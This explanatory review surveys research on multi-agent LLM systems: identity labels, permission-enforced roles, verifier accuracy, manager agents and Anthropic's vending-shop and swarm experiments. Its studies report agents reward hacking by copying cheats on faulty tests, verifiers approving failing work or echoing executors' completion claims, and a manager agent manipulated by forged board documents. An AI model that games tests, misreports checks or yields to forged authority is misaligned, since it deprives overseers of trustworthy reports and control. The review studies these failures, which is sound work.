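Hiding who wrote each answer could do harm if one author is a real expert. Choi, Zhu and Li tried to check this by giving one instance a doctor persona and another a general assistant persona. Anonymity made other instances adopt each one's answers a third less often. But the two were about equally accurate, at around 80%, so the doctor had no greater expertise for anonymity to hide. The published debate prompt also doesn't tell an instance which persona its peer has. A better test would give the doctor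 label to a stronger model, or to one with access to the patient's records.

### Factions among model families

Systems that combine models from several developers may also show each agent which model family the others belong to. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of these labels in groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents from up to five families, including Qwen, Gemma and GPT-OSS. The agents in each group shared one goal, and none had a persona or a private reward.

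The groups played two games. In Leader Election, three quarters of the agents had to vote for the same candidate within 20 rounds. In Exclusion, they had to keep agreeing on an agent to remove until only a few were left. In each round, every agent voted and sent a message to two others. The researchers ran the games without family labels, with true labels, with shuffled labels that no longer matched the models, and with colours in place of family names.

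Del Giudice and colleagues then looked for clusters of agents that tended to adopt each other's votes. They scored how well the clusters matched the labels, from about 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). Without labels, the clusters bore almost no relation to the real families (0.02 to 0.08). True labels raised the score to between 0.24 and 0.53 in Leader Election and between 0.55 and 0.76 in Exclusion. With shuffled labels, the clusters followed the false labels much more closely than the real families. Colour labels also split the groups, with scores of up to 0.95. The agents were therefore not mainly recognising similar models or reacting to a brand's reputation.

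The models could not reliably identify their own family. They named it correctly in 35% of answers when they had no label, and repeated a false label in 78% of answers when given one. In one election, a Qwen model told it was Gemma described the vote as a race between a "Qwen-led coalition" and "a unified GPT front".

The divisions made it harder to reach decisions. The table includes a third task, in which the elected leader's answer to a GPQA Diamond science question became the group's answer.

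| Task | Agents | Success without labels | Success with true labels | Success with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader Election | 9 | 100% | 96% | 97% |
| Leader Election | 12 | 99% | 86% | 96% |
| Leader Election | 25 | 99% | 84% | 85% |
| Exclusion | 9 | 100% | 89% | 95% |
| Exclusion | 12 | 83% | 50% | 58% |
| Exclusion | 25 | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Science questions | 9 | 82% | 75% | 72% |
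| Science questions | 12 | 72% | 64% | 62% |

Del Giudice and colleagues report that success in the cooperative games fell from 96% to 81% when the agents saw true labels. These averages leave out Exclusion with 25 agents, which almost no group won even without labels. Including it, success fell from 81% to 67%. On the science questions, a group also failed if it didn't elect a leader in time, so the lower scores don't necessarily mean labels made the agents worse at science.

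The games may exaggerate how much labels matter in ordinary work. Agents had to converge on a name with little information, and a visible label was one of the few differences between candidates. Under the Leader Election prompt, the winner would speak to humans for the whole group and relay their orders, which also made the post sound worth competing for. But the science questions gave the agents something else to discuss, and their clusters still followed the labels.

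Family names and colours are identity labels rather than job roles, so the study doesn't show that titles such as "planner" and "critic" split a team. In many systems, each role belongs to a single agent, so no group shares it. Job roles also give agents a reason to work with agents in other roles, since a programmer needs a reviewer. The risk of a split is probably greater if a system has five "builders" and five "inspectors", because even meaningless colours divided a group. An experiment could test this by giving ten agents the same task and changing only those two labels.

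### Differences that nobody assigned

Hiding model family names could also help a mixed group keep its variety. El Kandoussi (2026), in *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, put seven different models in a group chat to plan projects such as a food delivery app. The prompt gave each model a neutral name, such as Agent-A, and listed the others, but assigned no roles. Two other models labelled nearly 14,000 messages for behaviours such as taking the lead, agreeing, making small talk and giving technical detail.

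El Kandoussi measured how similar the agents in a group were in their mix of behaviours, with 1 meaning identical. The mixed group averaged 0.56 and a group of eight copies of Llama 3.3 70B averaged 0.85, so the agents in the mixed group had taken on more distinct roles without being instructed to. When the prompt used the models' real names instead of neutral ones, similarity rose to 0.77 because all of them shifted towards technical talk and led or agreed less. With an empty prompt, similarity reached 0.89.

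Real names made the models behave more alike here, while family labels divided the agents in the voting games. These results are compatible because agents can write similarly and still vote for different candidates.

El Kandoussi also ran each model alone and found these behaviours in only 4.2% of messages, compared with 64.3% in groups. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because an agent on its own has nobody to agree with or lead. The groups sometimes adapted when a member failed. An eighth model in the chat returned only error messages, and other agents responded to its absence in 6 of 21 runs, usually just by pointing it out.

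The study didn't measure whether the varied groups made better plans, and it had no group with assigned roles for comparison. It does suggest that a developer who wants agents to behave differently may do better to use different models than copies of the same one.

### Anonymity and accountability

Agents can be anonymous to each other even though the operator needs to know which model did what. If a faulty patch reaches a product, the operator has to find the instance that wrote it, the model it ran on and the instance that approved it. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend that the software coordinating the agents keep a record of each one's model and developer, while the agents see only what the task requires.

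Their experiment shows that this can work with partial anonymity. In the unlabelled games, each agent still had a name such as "agent_3", so the others could address it and remember what it had said. Choi, Zhu and Li's debates also hid from each instance which answer was its own. That suits a choice between two finished answers, but it would be awkward on a long project, where an agent has to know what it has already done.

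Text can still contain clues to which model wrote it after names are removed. Dietrich (2026), in *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, tested whether political analyses from four model families could be told apart without names. A small classifier trained for the task scored 0.978 out of 1 on analyses of new statements. Claude Sonnet 4.6, given no examples, identified the family about 70% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Llama 3.3 70B did no better than guessing. Dietrich concludes that full anonymity would require rewriting the text, which could change its meaning.

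Agents may not act on such clues. In the voting games, messages from a model's own family were slightly more predictable to it even without labels, but the models didn't form factions by family. Hiding the names may therefore be enough for ordinary cooperation. It is less reassuring when a model has a reason to look for its own kind, such as when it must decide whether to report another copy of itself.

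Anonymity can also hide facts an agent should know, such as which of its peers has run the tests. A developer can share that information, ideally with the test results, without naming the model or giving it a title.

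## Planner, executor and verifier: roles in prompts and roles enforced by permissions

A developer can tell an instance in its prompt not to edit files, or can give it no means of editing them. Most of the roles discussed so far existed only in prompts, which a model can ignore. *How AI Agents Discover Scientific Equations* (2026) describes a team in which one instance of Claude Opus 4.8 led the work and another checked the resulting formulas. The prompt told the leader to leave the checking to the verifier, but the leader ran 5,733 tests itself. This did no obvious harm, because the verifier still caught two real errors. But an instance that takes over another's job can remove the check the second role was meant to provide.

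Early evidence suggested that few failures came from instances breaking their roles. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) sorted the failures of seven multi-agent frameworks, including ChatDev, into 14 types. Disobeying a role specification accounted for 1.5% of failures, missing or incomplete verification for 8.2%, and incorrect verification for 9.1%. Changing ChatDev's role specifications or workflow improved its results by 9.4%, and adding a check against the high-level goal improved them by 15.6%. However, counting only failures leaves out cases where an instance breaks its role and the job still succeeds.

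### Three roles with separate permissions

*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a test in which software enforces the roles. Most of its 851 task templates are based on real bug reports from open-source software. Each instance works in its own container, a sealed-off environment that holds only the files its role may use.

| | Planner | Executor | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full requirements | read | no access | read |
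| Short brief | read | read | no access |
| Working files | no access | read and edit | read only |
| Commands and tests | cannot run | can run | cannot run |
| Executor's test logs | no access | read and write | read only |
| Final verdict | no access | no access | write |

All three instances can send messages, but no single instance can do all of reading the full requirements, changing the work and certifying it. An executor that takes a shortcut therefore can't approve its own work. However, the verifier can't run tests, so it has to rely on logs that the executor wrote.

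One task involves a program with parts in Python, Go and JavaScript. It fails to build because the tools expect different folder layouts. The working files contain three plausible layouts, and only the full requirements say which one is right. The team solved it as follows:

1. The planner found the correct layout in the requirements and sent it to the executor.
2. The executor, which had seen only the brief, changed the files to match.
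3. The verifier compared the work with the requirements and rejected two attempts that broke the build.
4. The executor corrected them, and the final version passed every check in a separate grading script.

A single agent with full access scored 0.45 out of 1 on this task, because it spent most of its turns on the wrong part of the build. A single agent with only the brief scored 0.10. Kim and colleagues combine such scores in a "teamwork necessity index":

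(team − agent with brief only) ÷ (agent with full access − agent with brief only)

A value of 1 means the team did as well as the agent that had all the information, and a higher value means it did better. These scores give 0.90 ÷ 0.35, or about 2.6, although the paper reports 2.00.

### Equal pass rates and different behaviour

Kim and colleagues tested what enforcement adds by giving models from three families 25 tasks, each in two versions. In the prompt-only condition, the instances had the same three roles but shared their tools and message history.

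| | Prompt only | Enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed | 42.7% | 40.5% |
| Verifier's attempts to edit the executor's code | 256 | 72 |
| Times the executor did its own planning | 261 | 416 |
| Average share of turns that broke a role | 6.4% | 6.2% |

The pass rates did not differ significantly. About 150 runs per condition may be too few to detect a difference of several percentage points, but the results show no sign that enforcement improved the work.

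When permissions enforced the roles, the verifier tried to edit code much less often, but instances broke their roles about as often overall. The enforced condition also separated the message histories, so the executor saw less of the planner's reasoning and had more to work out for itself, which may explain why it planned more. A third condition, with enforced permissions and a shared history, could have settled this, but it lost 48 of its 150 runs to a usage limit on Gemini 3 Flash, and the result was inconclusive.

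The counts of 256 and 72 are of individual turns, so a few runs with repeated attempts could account for many of them. Some of the drop may also come from verifiers giving up after an error message. But the practical difference is larger than the difference in counts, because the software blocked the 72 attempts, while a verifier with shared tools could carry out its edits.

Equal pass rates can hide this difference because they depend only on the final files. Suppose the executor's program has a bug. One verifier rejects the program and explains which requirement it breaks, and the executor repairs it. Another verifier rewrites the faulty lines itself and approves the result. Both programs may pass, but in the second case only the instance that wrote part of the final version has checked it, and models can be lenient about actions in their own earlier turns. If the verifier's repair is wrong,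 the team has no later check to catch the mistake. A grading script reveals it in an experiment, but a developer using the team for real work may have only the verifier's approval as evidence that the program works.

### Approving work that fails

Kim and colleagues measured the approvals in a larger set of runs, trying three small commercial models in all 27 possible assignments to the planner, executor and verifier roles. Of 2,025 runs, 1,083 produced both a verdict and a grade.

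| Verifier | Failing work approved | Correct work rejected | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 157 of 432 (36%) | 4 of 121 (3%) | 0.60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 140 of 233 (60%) | 0 of 98 (0%) | 0.40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87 of 113 (77%) | 16 of 86 (19%) | 0.04 |
| All three | 384 of 778 (49.4%) | 20 of 305 (6.6%) | 0.44 |

The verifiers rarely rejected passing work, but they approved about half of the failing work. Of all these submissions, 28% passed the grading script, compared with 43% of the approved ones, so approval was some evidence of quality even though most approved submissions failed. Rejection was much more informative, since 95% of rejected submissions failed.

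The other 942 runs ended without a verdict, for reasons including timeouts and technical errors. If all of them count as failing work that the verifier did not approve, the false-accept rate falls to 384 in 1,720, or 22.3%. That rate applies to a system that blocks everything without explicit approval, and it is correct only if none of the 942 submissions would have passed. The drop doesn't mean that the verifiers judged any better.

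Some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the grading scripts. On tasks that passed an audit, the false-accept rate was lower but still high, at 38.7%.

Kim and colleagues found three patterns in the 384 wrong approvals. Some verifiers, most often Claude Haiku 4.5, approved the work without looking at the executor's evidence. Others, most often Gemini 3 Flash, repeated the executor's claim that it had finished. Others tried to edit the code instead of judging it. Vague instructions can't explain these failures, because the prompt told the verifier to check every requirement independently and to approve only if the work met all of them.

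A small pilot with people had similar results. In 11 sessions with three-person teams, the human verifier approved the work every time, although the work passed an average of only 60% of the grading script's checks. When one person worked with two AI agents, the typical session lasted three minutes, and 16 of 17 people approved the result.

### Teams with and without a verifier

A poor verifier may be worse than none. On 155 tasks with Gemini 3 Flash in every role, removing the verifier raised the mean partial score (the share of checks that the work satisfied) by 5.5 percentage points. But Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest Youden's index of the three verifiers, so other models might have lowered the score less.

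A wrong approval leaves the work unchanged, so it can't lower a score by itself. A verifier is more likely to do harm through the changes it requests. In a task based on a bug in Django, a Python web framework, the executor had written a patch that would have improved the score. The verifier asked for an unnecessary safeguard, and the executor broke one of the original tests while adding it. The team scored 0.25 with the verifier and 0.33 without it.

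*Global Coherence* (2026) reanalysed TeamBench's published runs for six models and 28 tasks, and found that removing the verifier lowered the pass rate by 11 to 12 points. The two results are compatible because a verifier might turn some near misses into passes while making other submissions worse, which would raise the pass rate and lower the average partial score. The two analyses also cover different models and tasks.

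Kim and colleagues conclude that teams help on hard tasks and hurt on easy ones. They sorted the 155 tasks into five groups by the score of a single agent with full access. The team did 15.7 points better in the lowest-scoring group and 8.8 points better in the next, but 6.8 to 10.1 points worse in the other three. They argue that planning helps an agent that can't get started, while a verifier's interventions spoil work that is nearly finished.

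Chance would produce part of this pattern, since the same agent on a second attempt would also tend to score higher on tasks where it was unlucky the first time and lower on tasks where it was lucky. Running the single agent again on the same tasks would show how much of the difference comes from teamwork.

The comparison of 13 models on 90 tasks gives another reason to doubt the benefit of teams. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 7.8% of tasks alone with the full requirements and 27.8% as a team, but it also passed 27.8% alone with only the brief. GPT-5.4 passed 12.2% alone with the full requirements, 27.8% as a team and 35.6% alone with only the brief. An agent should not do this much better with less information, so something about the single-agent setup with full requirements may have lowered these models' scores.

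Single agents often forgot to write the final sign-off file. In the runs that *Global Coherence* reanalysed, ignoring that omission narrowed the team's lead from 35.4% against 15.9% to 36.0% against 31.1%, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. The comparison of 13 models already ignores missing sign-offs, so its odd results need another explanation.

### A reviewer that withholds approval

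A verifier can also approve too rarely. In *Beyond Division of Labor*, Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026) gave olympiad mathematics and science problems to teams with a planner, an executor and a reviewer. An outside evaluator knew the correct answer and gave a hint after each wrong submission, but the team could submit an answer only when the reviewer approved it. For comparison, they also ran all three instances with the same neutral prompt: "You are one of three agents collaboratively solving this problem."

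Without roles, the instances mostly stopped dividing up the work, but their first submitted answers were no less accurate. The teams without roles also recovered from a wrong first answer more often in all five combinations of model and test. Reviewers in the teams with roles often withheld approval, so those teams submitted less often and received fewer hints. Yang and colleagues then kept the role prompts for Gemma 4 but made the team submit in every round. On 400 problems, the rate of recovery from a wrong first answer rose from 19.8% to 61.3%, and they found no remaining difference from the team without roles.

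In this system, the power to block a submission mattered more than the division of labour. But caution was an unusually large disadvantage with this evaluator, because a wrong answer brought a useful hint and no penalty. Wrong attempts do have consequences for a team that deletes files or makes payments.

The study also enforced roles through the format of messages. For example, the planner's format had no field for a final answer, and the reviewer could accept the executor's answer but not write its own. Such limits can stop a model from doing another role's work without making it better at its own role. With these formats, reviewers approved more readily, and recovery improved, though significantly only for Llama 3.3. Overall accuracy did not rise, because 8% to 17% of runs used up their allowed retries without finishing.

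### The model that fills the role

The three verifiers in TeamBench had the same role and prompt, yet their scores on Youden's index ranged from 0.04 to 0.60. Reviewers of mathematics varied similarly depending on the model used. In *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested the choice of model more widely with a benchmark called AgentCARD. In one test, which required teams to use a range of software tools, the verifier checked the plan before the executor started and never judged the finished work.

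| Planner | Verifier | Executor | Accuracy | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | MiniMax-M2.7 | 83.8% | $0.039 |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | MiniMax-M2.7 | 80.4% | $0.070 |
| GPT-5.4 | GLM-5.1 | MiniMax-M2.7 | 75.3% | $0.050 |
| GLM-5.1 | GLM-5.1 | MiniMax-M2.7 | 74.5% | $0.043 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | MiniMax-M2.7 | MiniMax-M2.7 | 72.4% | $0.029 |
| GLM-5.1 | GLM-5.1 | GLM-5.1 | 71.6% | $0.075 |
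| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | 68.7% | $0.126 |

Accuracy varied by 15 points even though the role names stayed the same. Without a verifier, MiniMax-M2.7 reached 69.9% with GLM-5.1's plans and 80.4% with GPT-5.4's. Accuracy rose 13.9 points when GPT-5.4 checked GLM-5.1's plans, but fell 5.1 points when GLM-5.1 checked GPT-5.4's. Jiang and colleagues infer that a verifier is worth adding only if it could have made a better plan than the planner. This is plausible, but the evidence comes mainly from two models, and accuracy also rose 4.6 points when GLM-5.1 checked its own plans.

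The best arrangement depended on the task. On a set of real software problems, the researchers compared mixed teams with what the same money would buy if split between two single-model teams. GPT-5.4 planning for MiniMax-M2.7 scored 44 points above that baseline, and the reverse arrangement scored 8.1 points below it. The paper's introduction gives 36% as the loss from reversing this pair, but that figure comes from a different pair, with Claude Opus 4.6 planning for GLM-5.1. On questions about financial documents, mixing these models made almost no difference.

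The financial questions also show how to work out which role most needs a stronger model. Jiang and colleagues used a small Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters and a larger one with 27 billion:

| | Small executor | Large executor |
|---|---|---|
| Small planner | 28.7% | 60.0% |
| Large planner | 20.0% | 57.3% |

The value of upgrading a role is its average effect with the other role filled by the small and the large model:

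- executor: ½[(60.0 − 28.7) + (57.3 − 20.0)] = +34.3 points
- planner: ½[(20.0 − 28.7) + (57.3 − 60.0)] = −5.7 points

On a test of retrieving medical records, the pattern reversed, with 29.0 points from a better planner and 3.0 from a better executor.

A system can also choose the model for each role question by question. In *Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) used three older models, Claude 3.5, Amazon's Nova Premier and Mistral's Pixtral Large. Each model drafted a contribution for every role in a debate, all three scored the drafts, and the model whose draft scored highest for a role got that role. The table gives accuracy on 448 graduate-level science questions.

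| Who fills the roles | Two sides and a judge | Three reasoning methods |
|---|---|---|
| One model in every role | 44.6–54.2% | 50.5–58.9% |
| Models assigned at random | 50.7–55.6% | 53.6–60.3% |
| Models chosen for each question | 59.2% | 66.3% |

Choosing the models helped, but perhaps not because it matched them to roles. The scores depended partly on whether a draft reached the right answer, so the procedure may have identified the best answer before the debate began. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether submitting the best-scoring draft without a debate would have worked as well. Their abstract reports gains of up to 74.8%, but the largest relative gain in this table is about a third.

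None of these studies changed a role's name while keeping the model fixed, so they can't measure what the name adds. They do show that the choice of model can make a large difference.

### Dividing information as well as permissions

The model that writes the best code may not write the best tests. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) asked 15 models to write engineering simulation code and, separately, tests for such code. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote correct code most often, in 87.1% of attempts, but only 49.9% of its tests accepted correct programs and rejected faulty ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 82.4% for code and 82.6% for tests.

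Hamdi and colleagues then paired these two models as coder and tester. The tester received the requirements and a compiled version of the program, which it could run but not read. It wrote its own tests and told the coder which ones failed, without showing the coder the tests. Only the tester could approve the program, and only if every test passed.

This division addresses a weakness of self-checking. The researchers had examined 249 failed runs in which an agent checked its own code, and in 28.5% of them the tests contained the same error as the program. A tester that can't read the code can't copy its errors, although it may still misread the requirements in the same way.

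At best, these pairs had an 88.8% chance of succeeding in all three attempts at a task, compared with 78.8% for the best single agent that could run its code. But the single agents used other models, and Hamdi and colleagues did not test Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra alone with the same tools, so the improvement may come partly or wholly from the models.

This tester could run the program but not read it, while the reverse was true of TeamBench's verifier. Running tests may be more useful than reading the code, because it produces evidence that doesn't depend on the executor's account. Confirming this would require an experiment that compares the two on the same tasks and models.

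Several new frameworks let developers build such limits into the software:

- In *OpenCollab* (2026), a developer lists the tools each role can use and the roles it can message. The software refuses anything else and records the attempt. A role without an editing tool might still change files if it can run general commands, so the whole list matters.
- *L3M* (2026) splits a risky action between two agents so that neither can complete it alone. One agent can write a program but not run it, and the approval identifies the exact file, so nobody can swap in a different version afterwards.
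- *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) never treats a crash or a malformed reply as a pass. It also shows how enforcement can vary within one system. With Anthropic's software, each role has only its permitted tools, but with the OpenAI software used in the experiments, the limits on tools existed only in the prompt.

TeamBench's results give little reason to expect permission limits to raise accuracy by themselves. They are useful because they contain the damage when an instance ignores its role, and they leave a record of the attempt.

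### How an approval can spread cheating

When one agent's work is approved, other agents may treat the approval as a guide to what is allowed. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing grade by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong test, which a correct program would fail. The instructions banned code written specially to pass the test and told agents to report if a task was impossible. Teams also had a shared record of earlier submissions, which the software labelled "accepted" if they passed the visible tests.

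Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. With one accepted cheat in the record, GPT-4.1's rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. That may not be true of every Claude model, since Vaid, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

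Agents seem to treat the "accepted" label as permission to cheat. When lone agents were told only that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who had an empty record and weren't told this. But a cheat also shows other agents how to pass, even after it is rejected. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, down from 96%.

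In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, which makes it an excellent verifier by the usual measures. Yet 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw those cheats in the record also cheated. That is well below the rate after an acceptance, so rejection probably reduced cheating somewhat, but it is still about five times the rate for agents working alone.

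Warnings worked better when they came before an approval. After an honest agent pointed out the faulty test in the team's chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one already marked as accepted. Vaid recommends that a system run hidden tests before it labels any work as accepted. Deleting rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, though nobody has tested this.

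## Appointing a manager: two Anthropic experiments

A verifier judges finished work, while a manager also sets targets, hands out tasks and makes rules. Anthropic has twice made an agent a manager, first of an agent that ran a shop and later of swarms of agents that built a computer game. Both experiments ran for much longer than most laboratory tests, but neither isolated the effect of the manager title.

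### A chief executive for a vending machine

In 2025, a Claude agent called Claudius began running a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, where staff sent it requests over Slack. Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses, built the system. In the first phase, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, worked alone and lost money. Anthropic reported that customers talked it into offering discount codes, lowering prices and giving away items, including a tungsten cube.

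Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which Claudius got a manager, a chief executive agent called Seymour Cash. In Latent Space's podcast interview *Reality*, Andon Labs' founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, explained that Claudius behaved like a helpful assistant, and a helpful assistant says yes to a customer who wants something for free. They therefore prompted Seymour to put profit first.

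Seymour could set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report back in a shared Slack channel. In one message, Seymour said that it had to approve every financial decision and that every price had to leave a margin of at least 50%. It also miscalculated the gap between revenue of $2,649.20 and the quarterly target of $15,000 by about $64. The role came with instructions, targets and approval powers as well as a title, but Seymour ran on the same underlying model as Claudius.

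Anthropic doesn't describe any software that stopped Claudius from acting without approval. When an employee reported thefts, Claudius offered the employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. It didn't mention that Seymour would have to approve the offer until someone pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire people.

### Fewer discounts and more refunds

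After Seymour's appointment, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. Seymour refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Anthropic notes that both gave up all the revenue from a sale.

We can't tell how many of the approvals were mistakes, because Anthropic didn't publish grades for Claudius's requests. TeamBench could measure its verifiers' false-accept rate because a script graded every submission. If only one request in nine was unreasonable, Seymour could have made every decision correctly, but Backlund's account in Latent Space makes that unlikely. In that account, Seymour would start out strict, then make an exception when Claudius described a customer's difficult situation, and their views converged as they kept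 talking.

Refusals probably explain little of the fall in discounts. Suppose the shop gave 100 discounts before Seymour arrived and 20 afterwards, and Seymour refused one discount request in nine. Claudius would then have asked for 22.5 discounts, of which Seymour refused 2.5. Claudius would not have asked for the other 77.5 at all. Seymour may have refused discounts more often than other kinds of leniency, but the refusal rate would have to be far higher to change the conclusion. Claudius may have asked for fewer discounts because it had a manager, or because something else changed.

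The shop may also have saved less money than the fall in discounts suggests. In an invented example, 100 discounts of $2.50 and 10 refunds of $10 cost $350. If discounts then fall by 80% and refunds triple, the 20 discounts and 30 refunds still cost $350. Anthropic gave no starting figures, so the real balance could be better or worse. It also didn't adjust the counts for sales. If the shop was selling more by then, some of the extra refunds would have happened anyway, and discounts fell by more than 80% relative to sales.

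### What else changed in the shop

Weeks with a loss became rare in the second phase. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, the shop made a profit every week from October 2025. But the manager was only one of many changes:

| Change | How it could help without a manager |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5, replaced Sonnet 3.7 | Better reasoning about prices and orders |
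| Stock records showed what each item had cost | Fewer accidental sales at a loss |
| Claudius got a web browser and better search | More accurate prices and cheaper suppliers |
| Claudius could send payment links | Customers paid before it ordered |
| Claudius had to check prices and delivery times before quoting | Higher prices and more realistic promises |
| A second agent, Clothius, took over custom merchandise | New profitable products and less work for Claudius |
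| Anthropic improved the prompts | Fewer unwise discounts |
| Staff grew tired of pressing for deals | Fewer requests for discounts |

Anthropic gives much of the credit to the required checks and the research tools. It also considers Clothius a success, partly because Clothius and Claudius had clearly separate jobs. It says Seymour "wasn't much help" and the shop may have made money despite Seymour.

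That is the judgment of people who watched the shop for months. In the first phase, Claudius had neither the required checks nor a manager, but it also ran on an older model and had fewer tools. Anthropic reports no test that removed only the checks or only the manager, so the claim that the procedures helped is no better tested than the doubts about the manager. It is easier to see how the procedures could help, though. An agent that has to look up a product's price gets information it didn't have, while a manager with the same model and the same records may have nothing to add.

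There is still a good case that Seymour helped. Anthropic appointed it partly to stop indiscriminate discounts and giveaways, and both fell. If Claudius requested fewer discounts because a manager might question them, that is a benefit, though it wouldn't appear in a count of refusals. The new prompts and less persistent customers could have had the same effect, so we don't know how much Seymour contributed. But the evidence that it reduced discounts is stronger than the evidence that it made the shop profitable.

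The need for a strict manager later declined. In the Latent Space interview, Backlund said that with a newer Sonnet model, Claudius had become better at not quoting prices that were too low. Seymour had moved on to new projects, such as selling a mystery box, while Claudius handled daily requests.

### A forged board document

Anthropic also let journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* try to break the system in their own newsroom. Wilkins reports in *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt* that about 70 of them joined the Slack channel. The reporter Katherine Long then persuaded Claudius, over 140 messages, to hold a two-hour event at which everything was free. Another employee later convinced it that charging for goods broke company policy, and it dropped prices to zero.

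Seymour did its job as the manager Anthropic had appointed and ended the giveaway. Long responded with forged documents in which "the board" suspended Seymour's decision-making power and all for-profit sales. Seymour resisted at first but eventually gave in, and Claudius made everything free again. The shop finished about $1,000 in debt.

A chief executive is supposed to obey the board, so Seymour's mistake was believing the documents were real. Laboratory tests have found that models often accept a claim because it is attributed to an authority. Seymour's title may also have made the forgery easier. People expect a chief executive to answer to a board, so Long could invent an order from one, but an agent called "price checker" would have no obvious superior to impersonate. This is a guess, since nobody tried the same trick on an agent with another title.

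Claudius had already fallen for a similar claim at Anthropic, during a staff vote on the manager's name. One employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", a name their colleague Mihir had suggested. Claudius later announced that Mihir himself was the new chief executive, and the people running the project had to give the job to Seymour themselves.

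In both cases, someone changed who was in charge by sending messages. A developer could prevent this by having the software accept changes to the manager's powers only from a particular account. The newsroom episode doesn't show how often such attacks succeed, because the journalists were looking for a weakness and could keep trying until something worked.

### Three ways to organise a swarm

The shop had one manager and one main worker. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a test with many more agents, published in August 2026. Swarms of 10 to 80 Claude agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. Every agent had its own virtual machine, and each swarm shared a forum and a store of code. Anthropic tried three prompts:

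- The plain prompt told the agents to form teams and work together.
- The role prompt told them which kinds of team to form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play-testing.
- The hierarchy prompt made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it.

Anthropic reports that the prompts made little difference. All three produced bad games that ran at speeds unsuited to people and had baffling interfaces.

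Coordination differed much more between models. Anthropic measured it partly by the share of pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) that the swarm merged into the main version. Swarms of 80 agents on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests but merged few, often because the changes conflicted. Newer models merged most of theirs.

A high merge rate can also mean that the agents avoided each other, so Anthropic measured code sharing as well. Let p be the share of a file that an agent wrote. Its code-sharing score, taken over all files, is

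Σ p(1 − p) ÷ Σ p

An agent that wrote all of one file and a fifth of another scores (0 + 0.16) ÷ 1.2, or about 0.13. An agent scores 0 if it worked only on its own files, and near 1 if it mostly made small additions to other agents' files. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes but shared little code. Only Sonnet 5 had both a high merge rate and a relatively high degree of sharing.

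These results don't rule out an effect of the hierarchy. Anthropic averaged both measures over the three prompts and didn't publish figures for each prompt. An average merge rate of 60% could come from three equal rates or from rates of 90%, 60% and 30%. The games are also a poor test, because a manager could have improved the teamwork without making such bad games noticeably better. Anthropic doesn't report whether the agents followed the chief executive's assignments or whether the chief executive caught any mistakes.

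Even the plain prompt asked the agents to form their own teams. In another Anthropic test, 45 agents with identical prompts and no assigned roles looked for security flaws in software, and they came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. If swarms can divide up work themselves, a list of teams may add little.

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, did estimate the effect of hierarchy separately. They sampled 90 versions of a simulated consulting firm, with 3 to 16 agents each, and scored each version's proposals for business value and for how well they followed Anthropic's ethical guidelines. Hierarchical firms scored slightly lower on both measures than firms with other structures did overall.

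The choice of model made a much larger difference. On a scale from 0 to 1, firms of Claude Opus 4.1 agents scored 0.483 lower on ethics than a single instance, but with Opus 4.5 the gap was only 0.045. But in one task, building a system to recommend news articles, the gap stayed at about 0.14 with the newer model. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), an experiment on trading, likewise found that an agent's model affected its negotiating results more than its instructions did.

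### When manager and worker share a model

Anthropic noticed that Seymour had many of Claudius's weaknesses and attributed this to their shared model. In one case, an engineer asked to lock in a price for a large quantity of onions to be bought in January. Seymour called the idea brilliant and proposed terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. Neither agent saw a problem until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

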